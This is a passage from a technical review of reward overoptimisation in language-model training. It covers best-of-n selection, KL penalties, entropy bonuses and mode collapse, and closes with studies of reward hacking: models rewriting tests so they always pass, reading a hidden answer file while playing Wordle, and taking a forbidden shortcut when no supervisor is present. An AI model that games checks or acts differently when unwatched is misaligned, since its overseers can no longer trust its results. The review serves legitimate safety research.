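The reward model's error, ε², is the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the reference model's responses. A method's regret is how far its expected true reward falls short of that of π*. Every selection method provably has cases in which its regret is at least ¼√(Cε²), however much computation it uses. With C = 100 and ε = 0.04, this lower bound is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

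For best-of-n, they proved an upper bound on regret. Leaving out constants and taking rewards between 0 and 1, it is

C log(1/ε)/n + √(nε²).

The first term shrinks as n grows, because the pool becomes more likely to contain a response as good as those from π*. The second grows because best-of-n can make responses the reward model misjudges up to n times as likely, which can multiply the average squared error by n. They also constructed cases in which regret grows like √(nε²), so the decline isn't just an artefact of a loose bound.

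Even with the best n, worst-case regret shrinks only like ε^(2/3), whereas the ideal is ε. At ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 0.01 instead of 0.001. Best-of-n's only setting, n, has to control both how widely the method searches and how much it relies on the reward model.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, separates these jobs. It gives each response in the pool a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if the score is below the cutoff λ, which is set so that the pool's average weight is 1. It then returns a response with probability proportional to its weight. A larger β makes the method more cautious. In the invented example, suppose the reward model scores mediocre, good and flawed responses at 0, 1 and 2. With β = 0.1, the target distribution gives good responses 98% of the probability and the flawed one 2%, and drawing more candidates doesn't change this.

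Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the percentage change in the model's accuracy compared with ordinary sampling, for each of four reward models. Best-of-n used n = 8,192.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
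| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n first improved accuracy and then pushed it below the starting level, while the pessimistic method avoided this drop. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did about as well as the pessimistic method or slightly better. The choice of reward model mattered more than the selection method. The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because β was tuned while n was left at a very high value.

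### Expected reward or win rate?

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n than the earlier paper. They measured success by win rate, the chance that the selected response is truly better than a fresh draw from the reference model, with ties counting half. They measured the reward model's error by how often it misorders two random responses. On these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

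The two results are consistent because expected reward and win rate weight rare, extreme responses differently. The cases where best-of-n fails in the earlier analysis involve responses that are rare under the reference model but greatly affect expected reward. These responses have little effect on win rate, which counts slight and enormous improvements equally.

Sriraman and Block have a good argument for not using squared error to judge reward models for best-of-n. Reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons, which show which response is better but give little information about how much better. Also, multiplying every proxy score by ten changes the squared error but not which response best-of-n selects.

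Win rate ignores the size of a mistake, which matters for safety. Suppose selection makes a response slightly better 99% of the time, gaining 1 point, and disastrous 1% of the time, losing 1,000 points. Its win rate is 99%, but its expected gain is about −9 points. Win rate seems reasonable for comparing everyday chat answers but unsuitable for judging whether a system avoids rare, serious harm.

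Maths problems can't settle the disagreement between the two analyses. When every answer is either right or wrong, expected reward and win rate amount to the same measure, and both analyses find well-tuned best-of-n close to optimal. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why many differences in their experiments were small.

In both analyses, too large an n also leads to reward hacking. To avoid this, Sriraman and Block draw a large pool of responses and return one at random from the top 1/M by proxy score. The developer can enlarge the pool without changing M. In the example, choosing from the top tenth returns a good response about 99% of the time. This rate depends only on the ranking, so it would be the same whether the flawed response scored 2 or 100. With a score of 100, the pessimistic method with β = 0.1 would put 99% of its target distribution on the flawed response, though such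 a score would violate the assumption of small squared error behind the method's guarantee.

### Softer selection and penalties for unusual responses

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares overoptimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. The paper proves that expected true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. It describes reward hacking as inevitable under common conditions, but its theorem also allows expected true reward to rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then rise.

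A single peak is easy to search for. The HedgeTune algorithm calculates where the peak lies from a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. In the invented example, it would find n = 44. HedgeTune can't work without a source of true scores, which could be a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every request.

HedgeTune can also tune two variants of best-of-n:

- Soft best-of-n picks among the n candidates with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), so a small λ makes the choice nearly random and a large λ recovers ordinary best-of-n.
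- Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the best. Under their assumptions, it closely approximates the ideal solution of reward maximisation with a KL penalty.

In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward for the top-scoring 5% of responses. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the right λ gained roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on preferences from a larger reward model. Tuning found the peak in true reward if there was one. The best choice was to skip selection when the proxy and true reward were always opposed.

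In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lowered the scores of individual responses that look unusual. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the reference model's ordinary responses. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar responses, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plain best-of-n peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%.

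Much of this gain seems to come from preferring typical responses. Selecting on the penalty alone gave 80.3% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it gave 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for reward and penalty together and 1.7% for reward alone. A preference for typical responses resembles sharpening towards likely ones and may have the same weakness. If a model seldom refuses a request that it should refuse, the penalty could count against a correct refusal because it is unusual.

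### When reward errors have heavy tails

The methods above limit how far selection moves from the reference model, and many developers use a KL penalty for the same purpose when training a policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL divergence gives no protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

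Suppose the chance that a response's proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t³ for large t. Rewards above one million then occur with probability 10^(−18). A policy that raises this probability to 10^(−5) adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, yet its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.0003 nats. A higher threshold gives the same gain with even less divergence. The policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time, so its average true reward need not improve. This does not work with a normal distribution, because extreme rewards are so rare that making them common enough requires a large divergence.

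Best-of-n offers some protection here that a KL limit alone does not, because it can't make any response more than n times as likely. Producing this policy would require an n of about 10^13. But as n grows, selection becomes more like conditioning on a very high proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy's error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, such conditioning eventually leaves average true reward no higher than it was before selection.

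They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored random token sequences with both and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result for Starling on random text. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences, but found none that would raise the average reward much without a large KL divergence from the original model. Using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, since they measured rewards rather than errors and could search only a tiny part of the space of sequences.

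Overoptimisation can occur even when a reward model's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that true reward can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens if errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. But Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, probably because errors and quality are related, and the features that inflate a reward model's scores also make responses worse.

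### What a broader pool of candidates changes

A developer can also change the distribution that the candidates are sampled from. Broadening it makes rare responses more common, including both good ones and ones that the reward model misjudges.

Suppose mediocre, good and flawed responses in the invented example are three options in a single choice, and the temperature rises from 1 to 1.5. Good responses rise from 10% to 19% of the pool, while flawed ones, the rarest option, grow more in proportion, from 0.1% to 0.9%.

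| n | Good, original pool | Good, broader pool | Flawed, original pool | Flawed, broader pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 34% | 55% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 16 | 80% | 84% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 44 | 95% | 68% | 4.3% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 37% | under 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The broader pool is better for small n and much worse for large n. In Huang and colleagues' terms, the coverage coefficient improves from 10 to 5.4, but the reward model's average squared error rises from 0.004 to 0.035. Broadening is more attractive when the scorer is reliable, such as a program that checks the answer, because better coverage then adds few scoring errors that selection can exploit.

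This is a reason to tune the reference model's temperature together with the strength of selection. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) adds such a temperature to reward-based selection and combines several reward models, calibrating the weights to reduce reward hacking. It reports better robustness with no loss of alignment performance.

The best n also changes with the pool, from 44 to about 15 in this example. It can differ between prompts too, because good responses and exploitable flaws are more common on some prompts than on others. A developer who picks the single n that maximises average true reward may therefore sample too few responses on some prompts and select mostly for the reward model's mistakes on others.

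## How KL penalties and entropy bonuses shape a trained policy

Unlike best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, which makes the model itself more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Trainers often add a KL penalty and sometimes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its output distribution spread out. Both terms counteract sharpening, and how strongly they do so depends on the size of their coefficients relative to the differences in reward.

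### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let R(y) be the reward of response y, π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model, and β the weight of the penalty. The trainer looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

To see why the solution given earlier is the best one, write it as a target distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

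where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for the reward gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When this expression replaces R(y) in the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that training with a KL penalty is an attempt to match a target distribution. The ideal policy is then as narrow or broad as that target.

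Z also cancels when we compare two responses a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β).

If outputs a and b have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If a's reward is 0.1 higher than b's, the ratio grows by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01.

Suppose a reference model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time, gives a bare refusal 18% of the time, and refuses with an explanation and an offer of safer help 2% of the time. The reward model scores these responses 0, 1 and 1.1, respectively.

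| β | Compliance | Bare refusal | Helpful refusal | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 59% | 36% | 4.5% | 1.18 |
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 82% | 15% | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 77% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.0455 | 0.0% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.04% | 99.96% | 0.01 |

Compliance has almost vanished by β = 0.1. Below that, β mainly controls how much a small difference in reward between the two refusals affects their probabilities, and at 0.01 the policy almost always gives the helpful refusal, which has the higher reward. That is fine if the helpful refusal really is better, but the same thing would happen if the reward model merely gave longer answers higher scores. If both refusals had earned a reward of 1, the bare one would have stayed nine times as common as the helpful one at every β.

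### What an entropy bonus adds

The KL penalty already contains an entropy term. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out the identity

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y).

The first part rewards spread, and the second rewards responses that are likely under the reference model. An entropy bonus of weight c raises the weight on H(π) from β to β + c and leaves the second part at β. The same argument as before then gives the optimum

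π(y) ∝ exp((R(y) + β log π_ref(y)) / (β + c)).

The bonus therefore divides the reward and the reference model's log-probability by the same larger number, which is equivalent to sampling the KL optimum at a whole-response temperature of 1 + c/β. The ranking of responses stays the same, but every gap in log-probability between them shrinks, whether it reflects a sound judgement or a mistake by the reward model.

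In the example at β = 0.1, an entropy bonus of c = 0.1 raises the probability of the helpful refusal from 23% to 35%. It also raises the probability of compliance from 0.015% to 0.9%, a 59-fold increase. Doubling the KL penalty to β = 0.2 instead of adding the bonus would raise compliance further, to 2.5%, because it pulls the policy back towards a reference model that usually complied.

### When the correct optimum is narrow

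Researchers use "mode collapse" to describe a trained policy that produces only one or a few kinds of good response. They often blame poor exploration or too weak a penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, a narrow policy is the optimal solution to the training objective. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one response more than 10^43 times as likely under the optimal policy as another that was equally likely under the reference model. When every correct answer earns the same reward, as in most maths training, a correct answer that was rare in the reference model stays rare relative to the common one, and lowering β does not change this. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight c makes the optimal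 policy proportional to exp(R/c), where R is the reward, so small reward gaps can still produce very large differences in probability.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that mode collapse is ruled out, because the optimal policy gives every response some probability if the reference model does. But this only rules out a probability of exactly zero, and a response with probability 10^(−43) will never appear in practice.

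GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the rewards so that the optimum is broad. Their method picks a threshold for a good response and an anchor z, the good response that is likeliest under the reference model. Every response y above the threshold then receives the reward

R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)),

and the others keep their original rewards. The added term exactly offsets the reference model's preference for the anchor, so all good responses end up equally likely. In the refusal example at β = 0.1, with a threshold of 1, the helpful refusal's reward becomes 1.22 and the two refusals split the probability evenly.

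In a chat experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained against one reward model and scored with another. The two versions of the method scored 1.45 and 1.60 on the second reward model, compared with 1.32 and 1.28 for two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. The standard errors were about 0.1, so only the better version is clearly ahead. The method ignores real differences in quality among responses above the threshold. It also gives the largest increases to the rarest responses, so a rare response that passes the threshold by mistake would gain as much as a rare good one.

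### Collapse that the optimum does not explain

A simpler experiment in the same paper suggests that the shape of the optimum doesn't fully explain how the trained policy behaves. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both equally. With ordinary KL regularisation, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the reference model favoured. Their formula explains why 1 was the more common result. But equal rewards should preserve the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the formula doesn't explain why the other answer disappeared, unless the reference model hardly ever gave it. It also can't explain a run that settled on 2.

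Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause in the path that training takes. They consider a policy that picks among a few outcomes and follows the gradient of average reward. If p is an outcome's probability and a its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average, then

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂.

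Two outcomes with equal rewards have equal advantages, so the more likely one grows faster. Suppose two good responses start at 30% and 10% and a bad one at 60%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. If we follow the equation until the bad response falls to 1%, the ratio between the good ones rises from 3:1 to roughly 24:1. The optimum under a KL penalty would have kept the ratio at 3:1.

Sinha and colleagues' theorem covers only average reward, although they call collapse inevitable and say that their equation holds with or without KL regularisation. Adding a KL penalty changes the gradient and gives the problem a single optimum with a finite ratio. Even without a penalty, the drift weakens, because every advantage is zero once the policy produces only equally rewarded outcomes.

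Their remedy divides each reward by how often its outcome appears in the batch, which makes the stable policy choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. On HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid answers, this raised the share of valid answers the model found from 16% to 44% in causal inference, from 32% to 90% in 3D reconstruction and from 10% to 61% in a Boolean program task. Choosing in proportion to reward suits puzzles where wrong answers earn nothing, but it would work poorly for requests the model should refuse. If refusing earned 1 and complying earned 0.1, the model would comply about 9% of the time.

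Small batches can also cause collapse. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, distinguish moderate sharpening, in which no correct type of response loses probability, from over-sharpening, in which at least one does. They prove that the ideal KL optimum always sharpens moderately when all correct responses earn the same reward. Real training estimates the objective from a handful of samples, and the optimum for a batch of G samples is proportional to

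π_ref(y) exp(N(y) A(y) / (βG)),

where N(y) is the number of times y appears in the batch and A(y) is its advantage. A response that is missing from the batch gets no push of its own, so it shrinks whenever the others grow overall.

Suppose a model gives a common correct solution 60% of the time, a rarer correct one 10% and a wrong answer 30%. A batch of eight samples has a 43% chance of missing the rarer solution. If the batch contains six common solutions and two wrong answers, the batch optimum at β = 1, with advantages scaled by their standard deviation, is 76%, 8% and 16%. The rarer solution loses a fifth of its probability even though it is correct. One gradient step moves the policy only part of the way to this optimum, but as the solution becomes rarer, the next batch is more likely to miss it.

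Fan and colleagues trained a tiny classifier to label a Persian cat, counting both "Cat" and "Persian" as correct. It always collapsed onto one label, and early sampling noise determined which. Larger batches delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Training on Persians also reduced accuracy on Siamese cats, which were not in the training data. Accuracy fell faster when the two breeds' features were more similar. Narrowing on one prompt can therefore spread to related prompts through shared weights.

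To counter this, they gave more weight to correct answers on prompts where most samples were wrong. With Qwen3-14B, average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 70.3% for the best competing method to 71.2%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight rose from 77.0% to 78.8%. Both gains are small, but the larger one is on the second measure, where varied answers help.

Dymetman considers models that can't represent the ideal target. When rewards are either right or wrong, shrinking β moves the optimum towards the reference model restricted to its correct responses, which keeps all the variety among correct answers. A real network may be unable to match this target. Because a small β gives correctness far more weight than closeness to the reference model, the best available policy may then be one that has memorised a few correct responses.

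His example uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which are correct if the first and last symbols match. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't check the rule directly. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the restricted reference model gives nearly half its probability to the other six correct sequences. At β = 0.1, the policy puts 97% on 000 alone.

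Dymetman notes that the same limited policy could have come much closer to the ideal target. But one such policy is correct only about 39% of the time, so some of the variety had to be lost for the policy to be correct more often. He also reports that a policy able to represent the target exactly still collapsed at small β when training began from the reference model. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. This supports the view that the final policy depends on the course of training as well as on the optimum it aims for.

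| Source | Predicted fate of equally rewarded responses | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| GX-Chen and colleagues | They keep the reference model's ratio | Rescale rewards above a threshold |
| Sinha and colleagues | The likelier one pulls further ahead | Divide rewards by frequency |
| Fan and colleagues | Those missing from a batch lose ground | Give more weight to hard prompts |
| Dymetman | Only a few survive if the model can't represent the target | Use a different divergence |

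Repeating a run with new random seeds would distinguish between some of these explanations. If the optimum alone determined the result, every run would favour the reference model's preferred answer to the same degree, whereas sampling noise would lead different runs to favour different answers. The 1-or-2 experiment seems to show both effects, since the policy clearly favoured one answer but collapsed further than the optimum requires.

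Researchers also disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence matters. GX-Chen and colleagues say that it matters less than the size of β and the scale of the rewards, because penalties in either direction can have broad or narrow optima. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the usual direction, KL(policy ‖ target), for concentrating the policy on some likely regions of the target and neglecting others. Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, report that a different divergence improved both single-attempt and multiple-attempt accuracy in maths and database-query tasks. Much of this disagreement depends on whether a language model can represent the target. Minimising the divergence in either direction leads to the same distribution if the model can represent the target. Otherwise, the direction determines which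 parts of the target the model fails to match.

### Why entropy bonuses harm long responses

In practice, trainers apply the entropy bonus to each token's distribution. Like a high sampling temperature, this moves some probability to senseless tokens. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRE* that the damage builds up as responses get longer. If each token has probability ε of being senseless, and one senseless token ruins the response, then a response of T tokens has probability (1 − ε)^T of not being ruined. With ε = 0.001, this probability is 97% for 32 tokens, 60% for 512 and 0.03% for 8,192.

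In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with an entropy bonus, no KL penalty and different limits on response length. Bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved maths accuracy when the limit was 512 tokens, but every weight they tried reduced it at 4,096 tokens or more. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, a weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points at 32 tokens and by 64 points, essentially all of the model's accuracy, at 512 tokens.

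Mild bonuses did much less damage. With the full length limits, a weight of 0.001 lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.4 points in maths and 0.9 in Countdown, but slightly raised both scores for a seven-billion-parameter model. A uniform bonus large enough to preserve much variety may also ruin long responses.

*TRE* instead applies the entropy bonus only among plausible tokens, such as those that top-p sampling at 0.99 would keep. This raised the small model's accuracy from 57.0% to 58.3% in maths and from 64.1% to 67.0% in Countdown. Its average score from a learned preference model also rose, from 3.24 to 3.88. Huang, Lu and colleagues treated that score as the true reward, so that gain could include some reward hacking.

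### Majority views and the variety of answers

Narrowing has a further cost when people disagree about which answer is better. Preference training usually fits a reward model in which the reward gap between two responses equals the log of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If a share p of raters prefers it, the gap is log(p/(1 − p)), and the KL optimum multiplies the reference ratio by

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

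Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved a version of this result. It also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. They give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. If the reference model is neutral between two answers and 80% of raters prefer one, the trained policy gives that answer 99.9999% of the time at β = 0.1. If only 51% prefer it, the policy still gives it 98% of the time at β = 0.01.

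Slocum and colleagues attribute the majority's inflated share to the KL penalty, which is slightly misleading, since removing the penalty would make that share larger still. More usefully, they point out that a trainer who raises the penalty's weight, β, to preserve minority answers also ties the policy more closely to the reference model. Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy and reference terms separate weights, which amounts to adding an entropy bonus, with weight c, to the KL penalty. When β + c = 1, the policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its share of support, adjusted by a weakened preference for answers that were likely under the reference model.

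Whether that is desirable depends on why raters disagree. A model that always gives the majority's answer on how best to reduce income inequality hides a real dispute. But if 80% of raters want a model to refuse a dangerous request, a model that represented them proportionally would comply one time in five. Disagreement can also come from error. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of their training sets, probably largely because of noise, and say that overweighting the majority somewhat can help in such cases. Their method worked best when set between ordinary preference training and full proportionality.

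A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than a DPO model sampled at higher token-level temperatures. This held for all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Soft Preference Learning also beat temperature combined with top-p, top-k or min-p on six of the nine. It outperformed DPO by 10% on hard grade-school maths problems with 128 attempts, but ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The method also reduced overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. These comparisons measured the quality and diversity of the answers, but not whether they matched the views of any actual population.

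Preference training does not always reduce the number of functionally distinct answers a model gives, meaning answers that differ in more than wording. In GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment, this count was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after RLOO, differences well within the standard errors of about 0.25. Variety in word sequences rose from 0.41 to about 0.5, while variety in meaning, measured from numerical representations of the text, fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The model was already a chat model, so earlier training may already have narrowed its answers. The test also used creative prompts, for which many answers are acceptable, and the majority effect could be stronger on questions where raters hold opposing views.

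## Whether a broader policy exploits its reward less during training

A KL penalty or an entropy bonus keeps a policy broader during training. This extra breadth could stop the policy from settling on an exploit, a particular way of hacking its reward, but it could also make an exploit easier to find.

The argument that broadening protects has four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning strengthens only the behaviour that the policy samples.
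2. An exploit is often simpler than the honest solution, so the policy tends to find it first.
3. A narrow policy then repeats the exploit and samples little else, while a broad one keeps trying alternatives.
4. The honest solution earns more proxy reward than the exploit, so training shifts towards it once the policy has sampled it.

The opposing argument begins in the same place:

1. Reinforcement learning strengthens only the behaviour that the policy samples.
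2. At the start of training, honest attempts are common and the exploit is rare.
3. A broad policy samples rare behaviour more often, so it finds the exploit sooner.
4. The exploit earns more proxy reward than most honest attempts, many of which fail, so training strengthens it quickly.

In both arguments, broadening makes rare behaviour more common. They differ on whether the honest solution or the exploit is rare, and each holds only if the rare behaviour earns more reward than the common one. Each could be right about different tasks. If the exploit earns the most reward, exploration can't keep the policy from learning it, because training would return to the exploit even after the policy had tried everything else.

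Suppose a policy chooses an exploit in a single decision with probability 0.001 at temperature 1, and each training step samples 256 responses (rollouts) from the policy. The exploit then appears about once every 4 steps. At temperature 0.7 it appears about once every 75 steps, and at 1.2 it appears in almost every step.

### How training finds rare exploits

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments with exploits whose initial frequency was known. The researchers secretly rewarded a one-billion-parameter Llama model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest, and counted the training steps until half the stories contained it. "Midnight", which began in 1.6% of stories, took 18 steps, and "copper", which began in 0.31%, took 45. "Tuesday", which began in 0.16%, was in 47.7% of stories when training stopped at step 100.

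They conclude that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify, and that rarity only slows the amplification. This goes further than the experiment shows. With 128 stories per step, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps from the start. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would have about a 1% chance of appearing in 100 steps. A narrower policy could make a real difference for exploits this rare.

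Prime Intellect also rewarded the word "silver" in prose that had to meet explicit constraints. The word took 77 steps to reach half the responses when the model could gradually improve at seven constraints, and 38 steps when the model earned credit only for meeting every constraint, which it almost never did. Consistent with the first argument, hacking is slower when the model can still improve at the intended task, but here the scoring rule slowed the hacking, not a broader policy.

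In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models on programming problems, mostly with a grader that accepted a test function written by the model. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the rollouts hack. Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 could make the onset earlier, which fits the second argument, since more rollouts give a policy more chances to find an exploit, though they don't make it broader.

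Factors other than discovering the exploit also affected the onset of hacking. Some models that hacked more often before training had a later onset. Training on easy problems first tended to make onset earlier, perhaps because correct answers to the later, harder problems were too rare to compete with the exploit.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports the opposite difficulty in trying to study hacking. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects this is because the models don't generalize hacking from one problem to the next, rather than because they discover exploits slowly. After fine-tuning on examples of some exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of new ones when told to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer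 than 5%.

A model can also be slow to find an exploit and then keep repeating it even when its weights don't change. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with the answer hidden in a file. The models that cheated often played several games before finding the file, and then almost always cheated again.

### A gridworld where entropy bonuses did not help

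Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether more exploration would lead a policy away from an exploit. They adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small grid tests, so that a language model reads the grid as text and picks a move. The prompt lists the available moves but doesn't explain the goal. An observed reward is the proxy, and a hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward.

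In the Boat Race test, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track. It earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also earn it by stepping back and forth over one arrow. The 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models both learned to do this. Their observed reward rose to about +22 while their hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about +50 for completing laps. There was no such gap before training. The 14-billion-parameter run stopped before it fully converged.

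Adding an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 changed almost nothing, and the models learned the same exploits. A coefficient of 0.1 made their outputs incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao report no values in between, so a useful setting may exist in that narrow range. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) attributes this sensitivity to a logarithm in the entropy gradient, which amplifies the bonus's effect on tokens with almost no probability.

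Çağatan and Zhao attribute the weaker bonus's failure to the difference between varying individual tokens and sticking with another strategy. If completing a lap takes eight unusual moves in a row, and the policy makes each one with probability 0.1, it succeeds once in 100 million attempts. Doubling that probability raises the rate to only about one in 390,000. A policy that chose its route at the start, picked the lap 10% of the time, and stuck to its choice would succeed once in ten attempts.

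Prompts that encourage exploration come closer to this kind of commitment. Çağatan and Zhao tried them in the Absent Supervisor environment, where a shortcut through a forbidden area reduces observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The model explored more at first but settled on the shortcut once it found it. Giving the model a longer record of its own moves didn't help either.

Limited exploration may not be the only problem, because the honest route may not earn more observed reward. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more observed reward when the supervisor is absent, so a policy that had tried every route would still take it. In Boat Race, completing laps may earn only slightly more than the exploit. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that Çağatan and Zhao tested without further training, completed laps and scored 48 on hidden reward, but its observed reward was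 24, barely above the 22 that the smaller models earned from the exploit. If training episodes were as long as those in this test, discovering laps would have put little pressure on the smaller models to abandon the exploit.

### Rollout temperature remains untested

Raising the temperature used to generate responses during training (the rollout temperature) is a simple way to make a policy produce more varied responses. But no published experiment seems to have varied it and measured reward hacking against a known true reward. Deng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 in all 325 of their training runs. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) compared several rollout temperatures and found that more varied rollouts helped early in training, but it measured reward and accuracy, not hacking.

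*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It trained a model to write code using a reward based on the model's own token-level entropy. The model collapsed into short responses at rollout temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. This reward doesn't check whether the code is correct, so even a much broader policy had no honest solution with a higher reward to find.

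Researchers also use "temperature" for how strongly reward shapes the target distribution, much like β in the KL optimum. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) reports that lowering this reward temperature could improve a speech model, but also made it much more prone to earning reward by cutting recordings short. The remedy was to start the temperature at 1 and lower it gradually. This result concerns a sharper training target and provides little evidence about more varied rollouts.

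Deng and colleagues' programming problems would suit a direct test. A researcher could train at several rollout temperatures, with repeated runs at each, and hold the number of rollouts and the KL penalty fixed. Evaluating all the resulting policies at one temperature would separate what they had learned from the effect of sampling temperature.

### How sharpening can entrench cheating

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of temperature after training. Their task has two files. One contains some numbers and a target, and the model has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The other contains the test that checks the expression. The model can edit both files, so it can cheat by changing the target or by making the test always pass. Passing the test earns the proxy reward, while solving the original problem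 earns the true reward.

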